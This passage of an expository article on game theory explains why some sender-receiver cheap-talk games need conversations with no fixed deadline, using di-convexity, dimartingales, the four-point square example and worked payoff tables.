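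The points that belong to $D_m$ for some $m$ are the payoffs of bounded talk, and they make up the di-convex hull of $S$. The hull is also the smallest set containing $S$ in which the pairs $(u,v)$ form a convex set for each fixed $p$, and the pairs $(p,v)$ form a convex set for each fixed $u$. Aumann and Hart (1986) studied sets of this kind, apart from any game, in *Bi-Convexity and Bi-Martingales*. A di-convex set need not be convex. In the plane, for example, the letter L is convex along every horizontal and vertical line but is not convex as a whole.

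The di-span of $S$ is the set of starting points of all dimartingales that converge to $S$. These are the payoffs that talk without a deadline can reach. The di-span contains the hull, since a conversation with a deadline is a special case, and it can be strictly larger even when $S$ consists of only four points in the plane.

In bounded and unbounded talk, the dimartingale reaches $S$ after finitely many steps. The di-span also covers everlasting talk, in which, as Forges points out, the dimartingale converges to $S$ but never reaches it.

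### Proving that a payoff is out of reach

To prove that a payoff is out of reach, we have to rule out every dimartingale that might start there.

In ordinary convex geometry, we can show that a point is not an average of points in some set by finding a linear function that is positive at the point and nowhere positive on the set. The corresponding tool here is a di-convex function, which is a function $f(p,u,v)$ that is convex in $(u,v)$ when $p$ is fixed and convex in $(p,v)$ when $u$ is fixed. It need not be convex in $(p,u,v)$ jointly.

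The value of a convex function at an average is at most the average of its values. Each step of a dimartingale changes only coordinates in which $f$ is convex, so the expected value of $f$ never falls from one step to the next. If the dimartingale reaches $S$,

$$f(\text{start}) \le \mathbb{E}\,[f(\text{end})].$$

If $f$ is nowhere positive on $S$, it cannot be positive at the start. So a single suitable function that is positive at a given point rules out every conversation starting there.

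We can apply this to type 2 in the forecasting game. At the prior of 20%, type 2 gets less than 3 in every one-round equilibrium and exactly 3 in the two-round equilibrium. To find out whether a longer conversation could give it more, let $p$ be the probability of type 1, let $u^2$ be type 2's payoff (the 2 is a label, not a square), and define

$$f = \max(u^2 - 3,\ 0)\cdot\max(0.3 - p,\ 0).$$

With either factor fixed, $f$ is a non-negative constant times a convex function, so it is di-convex. It is also zero everywhere on $S$. At beliefs below 30%, the receiver forecasts 0% or 20%, or mixes the two, so type 2 gets at most 3 and the first factor is zero. At beliefs of 30% or more, the second factor is zero. But at a belief of 20%, $f$ is positive whenever type 2's payoff exceeds 3.

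No conversation, however long, can give type 2 a payoff above 3, and the two-round equilibrium reaches that maximum. An ordinary convexity argument cannot prove this bound. We saw that an average of two endpoints gives type 2 a payoff of 4.5 at a belief of 20%, so no linear function can exclude that payoff pair from the averages of $S$.

The bound also shows how much the sender loses by not being able to commit. Type 1 never gets more than 8, so in any conversation the sender's average payoff over the two types is at most $0.2\cdot 8 + 0.8\cdot 3 = 4$. Suppose the sender could commit beforehand to a test that leaves the receiver with a belief of 0% one third of the time and 30% otherwise. At 30% the receiver is willing to forecast 40%. Type 2 would then get 4.75, and the sender's average payoff would be 4.2.

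The inequality holds at every finite step, but for open-ended talk it must also hold in the limit. It does if $f$ is continuous, like the function above, but it may fail if $f$ jumps. For example, the function that equals zero on the di-convex hull and infinity everywhere else is di-convex and separates the hull from every point outside. This proves that bounded talk cannot reach those points, but it does not rule them out for talk without a deadline, because a dimartingale could stay outside the hull at every step, where the function is infinite, and still converge to a point of $S$, where it is zero. The 1986 paper describes the limiting behaviour of dimartingales using both the hull and several notions of separation.

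If a continuous di-convex function excludes a payoff, no conversation of any length can reach it. Such a function cannot by itself show that a payoff requires exactly two rounds, or exactly five, because that payoff is reachable. Proving those results requires examining the sets $D_1$, $D_3$ and so on directly, as in the case-by-case argument about $D_1$ for the forecasting game.

### How many messages the players need

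A single report sometimes requires more messages than there are types. With the sender's payoffs fixed, a point is described by the belief and the receiver's payoff, which together have $K$ dimensions when there are $K$ types. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in $K$ dimensions is an average of at most $K+1$ of them. Hart gives an example with two types that needs three messages. Both types get 0 at each of three endpoints, where the beliefs are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 and the receiver's payoffs are 1, 0 and 1. The only way to give the receiver 1/2 at a prior of 1/2 is to use all three endpoints.

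That extra signal does little to help the players. The receiver could get 1 rather than 1/2 if the sender used only the first and last of the three signals. Hart proves that $K$ signals are always enough to keep the sender's payoffs the same without lowering the receiver's.

Hart's proof shows why two messages per player are enough when the number of rounds is unlimited. The players can divide a choice among many messages into successive choices between two. They can also replace a lottery with unequal odds by repeated fair tosses. To obtain odds of 2/3, for instance, they toss a fair coin until it first comes up heads, and count the result as a win if this happens on toss 1, 3, 5 or any other odd number. The probability of a win is

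$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{32} + \cdots = \tfrac23.$$

The procedure ends with probability one, but it has no fixed maximum length. Limiting players to a small set of messages may therefore turn a conversation with a fixed limit on rounds into one with no limit. This is another reason why lower bounds on rounds should allow large sets of messages.

### What the theorem assumes, and how useful it is

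Aumann and Hart assume finitely many types and actions. They let both players speak at the same time because the steps that change $u$ require jointly controlled lotteries. The players act after a conversation that may contain infinitely many messages. Without this idealisation, a dimartingale that converges to $S$ but never reaches it would not describe a complete play of the game.

Chen and colleagues wanted to find the best long conversation between an expert and a decision-maker in Crawford and Sobel's model. They call Aumann and Hart's theorem "as beautiful as it is intractable" for that purpose. The theorem does not formally apply, because the model has a continuum of types and actions. Their more important objection is that computing the di-span looks just as hard as finding all the equilibria directly, which they find not very surprising because the theorem states that the two problems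 are equivalent.

The objection is fair if the aim is to list every reachable payoff or to find the best one. The definition of the di-span refers to all convergent dimartingales but gives no procedure for finding them. Whether one can compute even the di-convex hull is a separate problem. But one can use the geometry for more limited tasks with little work, such as finding the highest payoff type 2 can get in the forecasting game.

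## Why is no fixed number of rounds always enough?

The forecasting game needs two rounds for its best payoffs, but in some games no fixed number of rounds, however large, can achieve everything that longer conversations can. In their 1986 paper, Aumann and Hart constructed a geometric example from four points in the plane, known as the "four frogs", and Forges then found games that contain it.

### Four points in the plane

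Put the receiver's belief on the horizontal axis and the sender's payoff on the vertical axis, in any convenient units. An informative report moves the conversation left or right, because it leaves the sender's payoff unchanged. A lottery moves it up or down. Suppose the players can stop talking only at these four points:

$$(3,-1),\quad (-1,-3),\quad (-3,1),\quad (1,3).$$

The conversation starts at $(1,-1)$, which is not one of them. A report leads either to $(3,-1)$, where the talk ends, or to $(-1,-1)$, where it must continue. The table shows the whole route, and both outcomes of every step have probability 1/2.

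| Position | Next step | Talk ends at | Or moves on to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | Report | (3, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | Lottery | (−1, −3) | (−1, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | Report | (−3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | Lottery | (1, 3) | (1, −1) |

The four positions are the corners of a square. Each lies halfway between the two points it can lead to, so the route is a dimartingale. If the conversation hasn't ended after four steps, it is back at its starting point.

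The talk continues past step $n$ with probability $1/2^n$, as when two players toss a joint coin until the first match. So it ends with probability one and lasts two steps on average.

It ends at $(3,-1)$ if it stops at step 1, 5, 9 and so on, which has probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac1{32} + \tfrac1{512} + \cdots = \tfrac{8}{15}.$$

Each of the other endpoints is half as likely as the one before it, so their probabilities are 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Weighted by their probabilities, the four endpoints average to $(1,-1)$, as they must.

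A mirror image of this figure appears in the study of partial differential equations, where it is called the "Tartar square". Meroni and Raiță (2025), in *Semialgebraic Rank-One Convex Hulls*, follow the same halving route around it. By their description, such routes can start only from points in the square, including its interior, and on the four segments that join its corners to the endpoints. From the centre $(0,0)$, for example, the players could first move to $(-1,0)$ or $(1,0)$, and then up or down to a corner.

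### Why a deadline rules this out

Suppose the players must reach one of the four endpoints by step $n$. Consider a last point at which the conversation can still branch, so that every branch from there leads directly to an endpoint. A single step changes only one coordinate, so these endpoints must share the other one. But the four endpoints are (3, −1), (−1, −3), (−3, 1) and (1, 3), and no two of them have the same horizontal coordinate or the same vertical coordinate.

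A last branching is therefore impossible. Any conversation that has a deadline and branches must have a last branching, so a conversation with a deadline cannot branch at all. The players can then reach only the four endpoints, however distant the deadline is. The argument does not apply without a deadline, because there need not be a last branching.

We cannot make the route finite by stopping at a late step and moving the leftover probability to an endpoint, however small that probability is. Suppose the players have gone once around the square and want to stop at $(1,-1)$. The preceding step was a lottery at $(1,1)$, which keeps the horizontal coordinate at 1. The only endpoint with that coordinate is $(1,3)$, so both outcomes of the lottery would have to lead there. The position before the lottery would then also be $(1,3)$, not $(1,1)$. The report before that would have to connect $(-3,1)$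 with $(1,3)$, which it cannot do because they differ in both coordinates.

No finite di-convex function can exclude this starting point. Let $f$ be one that is nowhere positive on the four endpoints. Its value at each corner is at most half its value at the next corner. Going once around the square gives

$$f(1,-1) \le \tfrac1{16}\, f(1,-1),$$

so $f$ cannot be positive at $(1,-1)$.

### From the four points to a job interview

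Finding a game with this property is harder than drawing four points. An action that is best for the receiver at one belief is usually also best at nearby beliefs, and where two actions tie, the receiver can mix them in any proportion. The endpoints of a game therefore include whole line segments, and any of these might provide the last branching that the four points lack.

Forges showed in *Note on Nash equilibria in infinitely repeated games with incomplete information* that a game can nevertheless generate the figure. Her survey recalls that in the spring of 1986 Aumann suggested she give the types and actions a concrete meaning. She did so in her 1990 paper on a job market, where an employer talks with an applicant and then decides whether to hire him and for which position. The applicant's type is his taste for different kinds of tasks, rather than the high or low ability that economists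 usually assume. Whatever his type, he does much better when the interview has no deadline.

The following game has the same property, and its payoffs make this easy to check by hand. The sender is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses one of seven actions. The sender's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 6 | 1, 11 | 0, 15 | 4, 18 | 0, 20 | 2, 21 |
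| Type 2 | 2, 21 | 0, 20 | 4, 18 | 0, 15 | 1, 11 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |

As the probability the receiver assigns to type 1 rises from 0 to 1, the receiver's best action moves from A to G, changing at 1/7, 2/7, 3/7, 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7. B, D and F give the sender a payoff of zero. If we think of the sender as a job applicant, these are three forms of rejection, and A, C, E and G are positions.

Without talk, the receiver takes D, which gives both types 0 and the receiver 15. Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because each type would get 2 by telling the truth and 3 by claiming to be the other type.

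### An equilibrium with no last round

In each round, the sender either admits to being a particular type or passes, and the players toss a joint coin in the same exchange. An admission ends the informative talk. After a pass, the talk ends if the coins match and continues for another round if they differ.

| Round | Belief before | Who sometimes admits | Action after admission | Belief after a pass | Action if coins match |
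|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Type 1, half the time | G | 1/3 | C |
| 2, 4, 6, … | 1/3 | Type 2, 3/4 of the time | A | 2/3 | E |
| 3, 5, 7, … | 2/3 | Type 1, 3/4 of the time | G | 1/3 | C |

The beliefs follow from Bayes' rule. In round 2, for example, type 1 always passes and type 2 passes a quarter of the time, so the belief after a pass is

$$\frac{\frac13}{\frac13 + \frac23\cdot\frac14} = \frac23.$$

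At the beliefs in the table, each action listed is the receiver's only best choice.

The sender's incentives depend on what the rest of the conversation is worth to each type. At the start of an odd-numbered round it is worth 2 to type 1 and 3 to type 2, and at the start of an even-numbered round these values are reversed. In an odd-numbered round, type 1 gets 2 from G if it admits its type. If it passes, it gets 1 from C when the coins match and expects 3 from the next round when they differ, which also averages 2. Type 2 would get 3 from G by falsely claiming to be type 1. If it passes, it gets 4 from C when the coins match and expects 2 from the next round when they differ, which also averages 3. The same calculation applies in even-numbered rounds with the types exchanged.

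Both types are therefore indifferent at every report. The sender also cannot gain by prolonging the talk, because the coins end it with probability 1/2 after each pass. The equilibrium gives type 1 a payoff of 2 and type 2 a payoff of 3. If the players tossed a coin at the start to decide which type has the first chance to admit, each type would expect 2.5.

This conversation is a route around the same square. If $p$ is the belief in type 1 and $u^1$ is type 1's payoff, the coordinates

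$$x = 6p - 3, \qquad y = 2u^1 - 5$$

turn the endpoints for G, C, A and E into $(3,-1)$, $(-1,-3)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. Type 2's payoff is 5 minus type 1's at all of them, so it adds no further dimension. The prior of 1/2 places the start at $(0,-1)$, on an edge of the square.

The receiver ends up taking C with probability 40%, G with 30%, A with 20% and E with 10%, and never rejects the sender. The conversation lasts 1.5 rounds on average and has about a 0.15% chance of going beyond the fifth round. But each report is credible only because another might follow. For instance, Type 1 is willing to pass in round 1 only because it may do well in round 2.

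### What any deadline costs

Under a deadline, both types of sender get 0 in every equilibrium of this game. To prove this, we can list every payoff pair available at each belief with a deadline, and check that allowing more rounds never adds a pair to the list. "Any share" of a pair means that pair multiplied by some number from 0 to 1.

| Belief in type 1 | Sender's payoffs (type 1, type 2) |
|---|---|
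| 0 | (3, 2), or the same with more than 3 for type 1 |
| Between 0 and 1/7 | (3, 2) |
| 1/7 | Any share of (3, 2) |
| From 1/7 to 6/7 | (0, 0) |
| From 2/7 to 3/7 | Any share of (1, 4) |
| From 4/7 to 5/7 | Any share of (4, 1) |
| 6/7 | Any share of (2, 3) |
| Between 6/7 and 1 | (2, 3) |
| 1 | (2, 3), or the same with more than 3 for type 2 |

The list includes every silent equilibrium. The shares come from beliefs at which the receiver is indifferent between an action the sender values and one worth nothing to the sender. The higher payoffs in the first and last rows are fictitious payoffs, which the theorem allows for a type the receiver has ruled out.

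Adding a lottery before one of these outcomes produces no new payoff pairs. A lottery averages pairs at a single belief, and the pairs listed at any one belief form a point, a segment or a half-line, which already contains their averages.

Suppose instead that they add a report. A report averages beliefs at which the sender has the same payoff pair. The pair (0, 0) is available at every belief from 1/7 to 6/7, so averaging them gives nothing new. Any other pair is available only over one unbroken range of beliefs, because (3, 2), (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2, 3) are in different proportions and so have no nonzero shares in common. Averaging gives nothing new there either. The fictitious pairs do not create an overlap. For example, type 2 gets exactly 2 at belief 0, but no share of (4, 1) gives it more than 1.

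Neither kind of step adds anything, however many times the players repeat it. At the prior of 1/2, the only pair on the list is (0, 0).

The receiver can still gain from talk with a deadline. Since the sender's payoffs are never negative, the sender's expected payoff can be 0 only if the receiver always takes B, D or F. The receiver does best with these actions when its belief moves to either 1/7 or 6/7, and it then takes B at the lower belief and F at the higher one. Each gives the receiver 18. The sender gets 0 either way, so it has no reason to object, and one round of talk is enough.

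Without a deadline, half of all conversations end with an admission, which gives the receiver a payoff of 21. The rest end with C at a belief of 1/3 or E at a belief of 2/3, which gives the receiver $15\tfrac23$. The receiver's average payoff is $18\tfrac13$.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Best equilibrium with any deadline | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| No deadline, as above | 2 | 3 | 18.33 |

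At this prior, a million rounds allow exactly the same equilibrium payoffs as one, so extending the deadline doesn't bring the players gradually closer to the last row. Someone who computed the payoffs for deadlines of one, two and three rounds would see no change and might wrongly conclude that further talk was useless.

### Whether both sides want to leave the talk open

Forges's result for the job interview concerns the applicant's payoff. An employer who gained nothing from open-ended talk would have no reason to agree to it and might insist on a deadline. Simon (2002), in *Separation of joint plan equilibrium payoffs from the min-max functions*, gives a variant of her game that addresses this concern. According to Forges, the variant has an equilibrium without a deadline that is Pareto better, ex ante, than every equilibrium of bounded talk. This means that neither player has a lower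 expected payoff in it, calculated before chance draws the sender's type, than in any equilibrium of bounded talk.

The game with seven actions also has this feature. Before the draw, the sender expects 2.5 without a deadline and 0 with one, and the receiver expects more than 18. If the players chose the length of the talk before the sender learned its type, and expected to play the informative equilibrium, both would prefer to set no deadline.

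### What happens if the players stop late

A distant deadline can matter even though the conversation is very unlikely to reach it. Suppose the players in the game with seven actions follow the equilibrium above, except that round 101 is the last.

In round 101 it is type 1's turn to admit. Passing used to be worth 2 to type 1, because it might lead to another round worth 3. Now passing leads only to C, worth 1, so type 1 always admits and gets 2. A pass then reveals type 2, and the receiver responds with A. But A is worth 3 to type 1, so type 1 would rather pass, and the planned behaviour in round 101 is not an equilibrium.

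The players need some other way to behave in round 101, where the belief is 2/3. The list above shows that every equilibrium there gives them a share of (4, 1), so type 2 gets at most 1. In round 100, type 2 is supposed to be indifferent between admitting and passing. But admitting is worth 2, while passing leads either to E, worth 1, or to round 101, now also worth at most 1. Type 2 therefore prefers to admit, and a pass would reveal type 1. The receiver would then answer a pass with G, which is worth 3 to type 2, so type 2 would rather pass after all. The plan for round 100 therefore fails too, and so does the plan for each earlier round in turn, back to round 1.

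The temptation in round 101 is large, but the players get there only if all 100 coin tosses come out different, which has probability $1/2^{100}$ whatever the sender says. At the start, therefore, no player can expect to gain more than a minute amount by departing from the plan, so the plan with a deadline is an approximate equilibrium. Its payoffs are nearly the same as those of the open-ended conversation. Even with a deadline after 20 tosses, the possible gain is less than 0.00001.

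The impossibility result applies exactly when players respond to every gain, however small, and know that everyone else does too. Any known deadline then removes the whole benefit. If players ignore very small gains, they lose almost nothing from a late deadline, so the result has little bearing on actual conversations between such players.

### Does any game need talk that never ends?

In the examples so far, the conversation cannot have a fixed deadline, but it still ends with probability one. This holds for the route around the square, the game with seven actions, and both of Forges's examples, where, as her survey notes, the dimartingale reaches its limit after finitely many stages.

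Players can talk forever without needing to. Suppose a sender reveals its type gradually, and its payoffs do not depend on what the receiver believes. If the receiver currently assigns probability $p$ to type 1, the next report moves that probability to $p^2$ or to $2p - p^2$, each with probability 1/2. The two new beliefs average to $p$. If $p$ starts strictly between 0 and 1, the belief never reaches 0 or 1 but converges to one of them. A single honest report would have led to the same final beliefs with the same probabilities, so the endless talk is unnecessary. A game needs endless talk only if some equilibrium payoff cannot be reached by any conversation that is certain to end.

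*Extended Conversations in Sender-Receiver Games* (Krishna, 2004) proves that, in finite sender-receiver games that satisfy a certain geometric condition, talk that ends with probability one can achieve everything that unrestricted talk can. In these games, the set of equilibrium payoffs stops changing after sufficiently many rounds, and an algorithm can compute it. Continuing to talk after an infinite sequence of messages also adds nothing.

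The result covers only games that meet the condition, so any finite sender-receiver game that needed everlasting talk would have to violate it. Krishna argued that if one of his questions has a negative answer in some game, the others probably do too. Fifteen years later Forges still knew of no such game, and the question seems to be open.

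## When is a fixed number of rounds enough, and can it be computed?

In the forecasting game and the game with seven actions, the two types of sender want different things, and the later reports depend on that difference. But many advisers want the same thing whatever they know. A broker on commission wants a sale, and a lobbyist wants a bill to pass. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study such senders, whose payoffs depend on the receiver's action but not on their own type. With such a sender, one round can achieve every payoff that a longer conversation can.

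### A broker on commission

Suppose a broker knows which of two funds, A or B, suits a client, and the client thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The broker earns 3 if the client buys A, 2 if the client buys B and 0 otherwise. The client gains 1 from the right fund and loses 3 from the wrong one, so the client buys a fund only when at least 75% sure it is the right one. Without talk, the client buys nothing.

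Honest recommendations are not credible, because the broker would recommend A even when B is right. But there is an equilibrium in which the broker says "A" whenever A is right and a third of the time when B is right. A client who hears "A" is then 75% sure that A is right, and is indifferent between buying and not buying. The client buys with probability 2/3, which makes saying "A" worth 2 to the broker, the same as saying "B". The equilibrium is worth 2 to the broker and 1/3 to the client.

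Lipnowski and Ravid show that the same method works in general. Let $v(p)$ be the most the sender can get at belief $p$ without further talk, when the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. Suppose some split of the prior leads only to beliefs where $v$ is at least $s$, and $s$ is at least $v$ at the prior. Then some one-round equilibrium gives the sender exactly $s$. At any belief worth more than $s$, the sender makes the message less informative, which moves the belief back towards the prior until $v$ is about to fall below $s$. There the receiver either gives the sender exactly $s$ or is indifferent between actions and can mix them to give exactly $s$. In the broker's case, full honesty leads to beliefs worth 2 and 3, and the broker moves the belief worth 3 from 100% to 75%.

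The sender's best equilibrium payoff is the largest $s$ for which such a split exists. As a function of the prior, this payoff is the quasiconcave envelope of $v$, the lowest function at or above $v$ that has no dips. For the broker, $v$ is 2 when the belief in A is at most 25%, 3 when it is at least 75%, and 0 in between. The envelope raises the 0 to 2. If the broker could commit to a test, as in Bayesian persuasion, the client's belief could end up at 25% or 75% with equal probability, and the broker would average 2.5.

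### Why more rounds do not help this sender

Suppose a longer conversation with a deadline gives this sender $s$. A report leaves the sender's payoff unchanged, whichever message the sender chooses. A lottery can change it, but at least one outcome is worth $s$ or more, because the outcomes average to $s$. Replace every lottery with its best outcome for the sender. The remaining reports still split the prior, and they lead only to beliefs where the sender can get at least $s$, so one round is enough by the argument above. A similar argument, using the worst outcome of each lottery, covers payoffs below what the sender gets from silence.

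This argument fails in the forecasting game because no outcome of its lottery is better for both types. Type 1 hopes the coins match, and type 2 hopes they differ.

Without a deadline, always choosing the best outcome might pick out an endless path of probability zero, and nothing guarantees that such a path leads to an equilibrium. In the supplement to *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid instead construct a continuous di-convex function for each payoff that one round cannot reach. For the broker, with $p$ as the belief in A and $s$ as the broker's payoff, the function

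$$f = \max(s - 2,\ 0)\cdot\max(0.75 - p,\ 0)$$

is zero at every endpoint and positive at a belief of 50% whenever $s$ exceeds 2. It has the same form as the function that limited type 2's payoff in the forecasting game. Their proof also covers games with infinitely many types and actions.

A trusted mediator can still help this kind of sender, even though extra rounds cannot. Corrao and Dai (2026), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, describe a seller whose payoff is the number of buyers who buy. Two general users buy unless they think the product is more than 2/3 likely to suit specialists, and one specialist buys if that probability is at least 1/3. At a prior of 1/5, only the two general users buy, and the seller can't raise this number by talking to the buyers directly. But if a platform takes the seller's report in private and then picks a public message at random, using the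 best rule it could fix in advance, the seller averages 7/3 buyers.

### When talk changes nothing

In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture, Wolitzky mentions a sender who always wants the receiver to take action 1 rather than action 0. Every equilibrium is then uninformative. Because $v$ has no dips, no conversation can improve on silence, and unless the receiver is indifferent at the prior, it takes the same action after every conversation, however long.

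The broker also prefers one action to all others, whatever the type. But the client has a third option, buying nothing, and the broker gives up some sales of A to avoid it. So identical preferences across types do not by themselves prevent communication.

A sender with transparent motives can always convey some information in one round if the receiver is estimating two or more quantities that can vary separately. Lipnowski and Ravid prove this by extending an argument of Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. The proof uses a circle of beliefs centered on the prior, so any two opposite beliefs average to the prior. If the sender prefers one belief to its opposite, moving halfway around the circle swaps the two and reverses the comparison. Somewhere in between, two opposite beliefs must be worth the same to the sender, who can split the prior into those two. The receiver's estimates then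 depend on the message, although its action may not.

### What the receiver can gain

The result about one round does not extend to the receiver. Lipnowski and Ravid give an example in which the receiver must estimate a number that is 1 with probability 1/8 and otherwise 0. It can estimate 0, 1/2 or 1, and it loses the square of its error. It can choose 1/2 in two ways, which are equally accurate, but one gives the sender 0 and the other gives it 2. The sender gets 1 if the estimate is 0 and 2 if it is 1.

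The sender gets 1 in every equilibrium, because some message must leave the receiver's belief at or below 1/8, where the receiver's only best estimate is 0. In one round, every message must therefore give the sender 1, so none can take the belief above 3/4, where the receiver would choose 1 and the sender would get 2. The receiver does best when its belief splits into 0 and 3/4 and it uses the two middle actions equally often at 3/4. Its expected loss is then 1/24, compared with 1/8 without talk.

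In a longer conversation, the players can instead toss a joint coin when the belief is 3/4. If their coins match, the receiver takes the middle action worth 0 to the sender. If they differ, the sender can expect 2, so an estimate of 1 no longer gives it more than it expects. The sender can then make another report that splits the belief into, for instance, 1 and 1/4. The receiver chooses 1 at the first belief and the middle action worth 2 to the sender at the second. This lowers the receiver's expected loss to 1/36, while the sender still gets 1.

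Repeated games with transparent motives follow the same pattern. Habu, Lipnowski and Ravid (2024), in *Knowing the informed player's payoffs and simple play in repeated games*, consider two patient players, one of whom knows the state but doesn't care about it directly. This informed player can reach any of its equilibrium payoffs by revealing information only at the start. The uninformed player may do better if the informed player reveals more later.

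Pęski's *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* assumes the opposite, that the state does not affect the uninformed player's payoffs. There are two states, and both players discount the future at the same rate. When the players are patient, equilibria in which the informed player reveals information in a bounded number of periods come arbitrarily close to every equilibrium payoff. This guarantee is weaker because the number of periods may have to grow as the approximation improves.

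### A receiver who cannot stop asking

An extra round never removes an equilibrium, because the players can always ignore it. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, argue that the chance to keep talking can still hurt the receiver. They assume that a receiver believes a sender's statement if exactly the types it describes would benefit from its being believed. In one of their examples, the sender has three equally likely types. The sender's payoff is listed first.

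| Receiver's action | Type a | Type b | Type c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| B | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 3, −3 |
| C | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| D | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | −1, −1 |

If the receiver listens only once, types a and b can say "I am a or b" and get D, while type c admits its type and gets C. The receiver's average payoff is 11/3. But a receiver who hears "a or b" would like to ask which. Types a and b would both answer truthfully, since each would then get 4 instead of 2. Type c, foreseeing this, would also say "a or b", then name one of them and get 3 instead of 1. The first statement is then no longer credible, and only an uninformative equilibrium remains, in which the receiver takes C and gets 3. The receiver would be better off if it could promise not to ask the follow-up question.

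This is an argument about which equilibrium the players will choose. The equilibrium worth 11/3 still exists when further questions are possible, because the receiver can treat every later answer as babbling. Baliga and Sjöström reject it because they think the receiver would believe the later answer.

They also argue that further questions can help the receiver by narrowing down vague answers such as "I am a, b or c". But the payoffs in their example need correcting, because after that answer the receiver is supposed to take an action that gives it 1, when another action would give it 5/3 on average.

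### Does the set of payoffs settle down?

Most senders' payoffs do depend on the type, so finding out how many rounds a game needs may require computation. For any fixed number of rounds, the computation is possible in principle. Finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe the endpoints $S$. By Carathéodory's theorem, each averaging step needs to combine only a limited number of points. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, the resulting set can then also be described by finitely many polynomial conditions. A computer can therefore work out $D_1$, $D_3$, $D_5$ and so on, and compare each set with the one before. If two successive sets are equal, all later sets equal them too, and the computer can stop.

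But it may never find two equal sets. In 2004, R. Vijay Krishna (not John Morgan's coauthor) asked four questions, the first of which was whether the payoffs eventually stop changing. They do stop in games that meet his geometric condition, which he relates to facts about di-convexity.

A deadline can leave the players worse off even when adding rounds no longer changes the payoffs. In the game with seven actions, the payoffs are the same for any fixed number of rounds from one onward, but the players can do better with no deadline.

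*Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) concerns a buyer and a seller who each know their own value for an item, in a model that includes Bayesian persuasion as a special case. If their payoffs stop improving after finitely many rounds, they must already be trading whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

### Computing where conversations can lead

When the belief and the sender's payoff are each a single number, the problem can be drawn in the plane. Meroni and Raiță describe an algorithm for this case that works for any finite set of endpoints. The algorithm draws a horizontal and a vertical line through every endpoint and marks every crossing. It then repeatedly deletes any crossing that is neither an endpoint nor between two remaining crossings on the same line, until none can be deleted. The four-point example starts with 16 crossings and ends with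 8, which are the endpoints and the corners of the square. The surviving crossings, together with the segments and rectangles whose corners all survive, make up everything that talk without a deadline can reach. Each surviving crossing that is not an endpoint lies between two others, so the players always have a next step until they reach an endpoint. For $N$ endpoints, a refined version takes time roughly proportional to $N\log N$.

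In the plane, any point reachable from the full set of endpoints is reachable from at most five of them. In three dimensions, when only one coordinate may change at a time, no fixed number of endpoints is always enough. Meroni and Raiță report that Jiří Matoušek found minimal configurations of every size, in which the route fails if any one endpoint is removed. A computer therefore can't find every reachable point by checking small groups of endpoints separately.

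The receiver's payoff $v$ also adds a dimension, but unlike the other two it can change at every step. With one number $p$ for the belief and one number $u$ for the sender's payoff, we can write each point of the conversation as a triangular matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & v \\ 0 & u \end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference between two such matrices has determinant $\Delta p\cdot\Delta u$, which is zero exactly when the two points have the same belief or the same sender payoff. The steps of a conversation are therefore rank-one steps, and results about rank-one convex hulls apply directly.

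Meroni and Raiță proved in 2025 that the rank-one convex hull of any finite set of such triangular matrices is semialgebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial inequalities describe it. Here the polynomials are linear or quadratic. The lines through the endpoints divide the plane of $p$ and $u$ into rectangles, and within each rectangle the highest and lowest values of $v$ are given by formulas containing only $p$, $u$, their product and a constant.

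The same representation works with more types if the belief and $v$ fill the top row of a larger matrix and the sender's payoffs fill the last column below $v$. Bernd Sturmfels has conjectured that the rank-one convex hull of any finite set of matrices is semialgebraic, which would cover these cases too. Meroni and Raiță give reasons to doubt a similar claim for arbitrary sets of permitted directions, but the steps of a conversation are in rank-one directions.

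These results concern finite sets, but a game has infinitely many endpoints, including line segments and an endpoint at every belief. The theorem therefore does not immediately give an algorithm for games.

### A set that never stops growing

The results above describe talk without a deadline. For bounded talk, the corresponding set is the di-convex hull, which mathematicians also call the lamination hull. Cryptographers use the same construction to bound the number of rounds in secure two-party protocols. Harris (2016), in *Upper Semicontinuity of the Lamination Hull*, found a set of five points whose lamination hull keeps growing at every step of its construction.

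For a version with convenient numbers, suppose each of the four endpoints in the four-point example gives the receiver 0, and add a fifth endpoint at the corner $(1,-1)$ that gives the receiver −16. From that corner, the players can go once around the square, ending at one of the original four endpoints with probability 15/16 and at the fifth otherwise. The receiver's expected payoff is then −1. It rises to −1/16 if they go around twice and to −1/256 if they go around three times, but only talk without a deadline makes it exactly 0.

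These five points could not be the endpoints of a game, because two of them share a belief but give the receiver different payoffs. In a game, the receiver always gets the maximum payoff possible at each belief. Such restrictions sometimes matter a great deal. With transparent motives and two types, a game's endpoints lie in the plane, like the four points, but one round is enough for the sender, because there is an endpoint at every belief and the receiver can mix to fill the gap wherever the sender's payoff jumps.

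But the set of equilibrium payoffs can also keep growing forever as rounds are added. An example is the game with seven actions plus an eighth, H. H gives the receiver the same payoff as C in both states, and gives the sender 2 if it is type 1 and 3 if it is type 2.

The players can follow the equilibrium that has no last round almost exactly, but the beliefs after a pass are 2/7 and 5/7 instead of 1/3 and 2/3. The eighth action lets them stop in any odd-numbered round, because the receiver can answer a pass with H. Type 1 then gets 2 whether it passes or admits its type, and type 2 gets 3 either way. The sender's payoffs are therefore the same with and without a deadline, but the receiver's improve as the deadline gets later.

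| Deadline | Chance of ending with H | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 70% | 17.5 |
| 3 rounds | 2.8% | 18.76 |
| 5 rounds | 0.112% | 18.8104 |
| None | 0 | 18.8125 |

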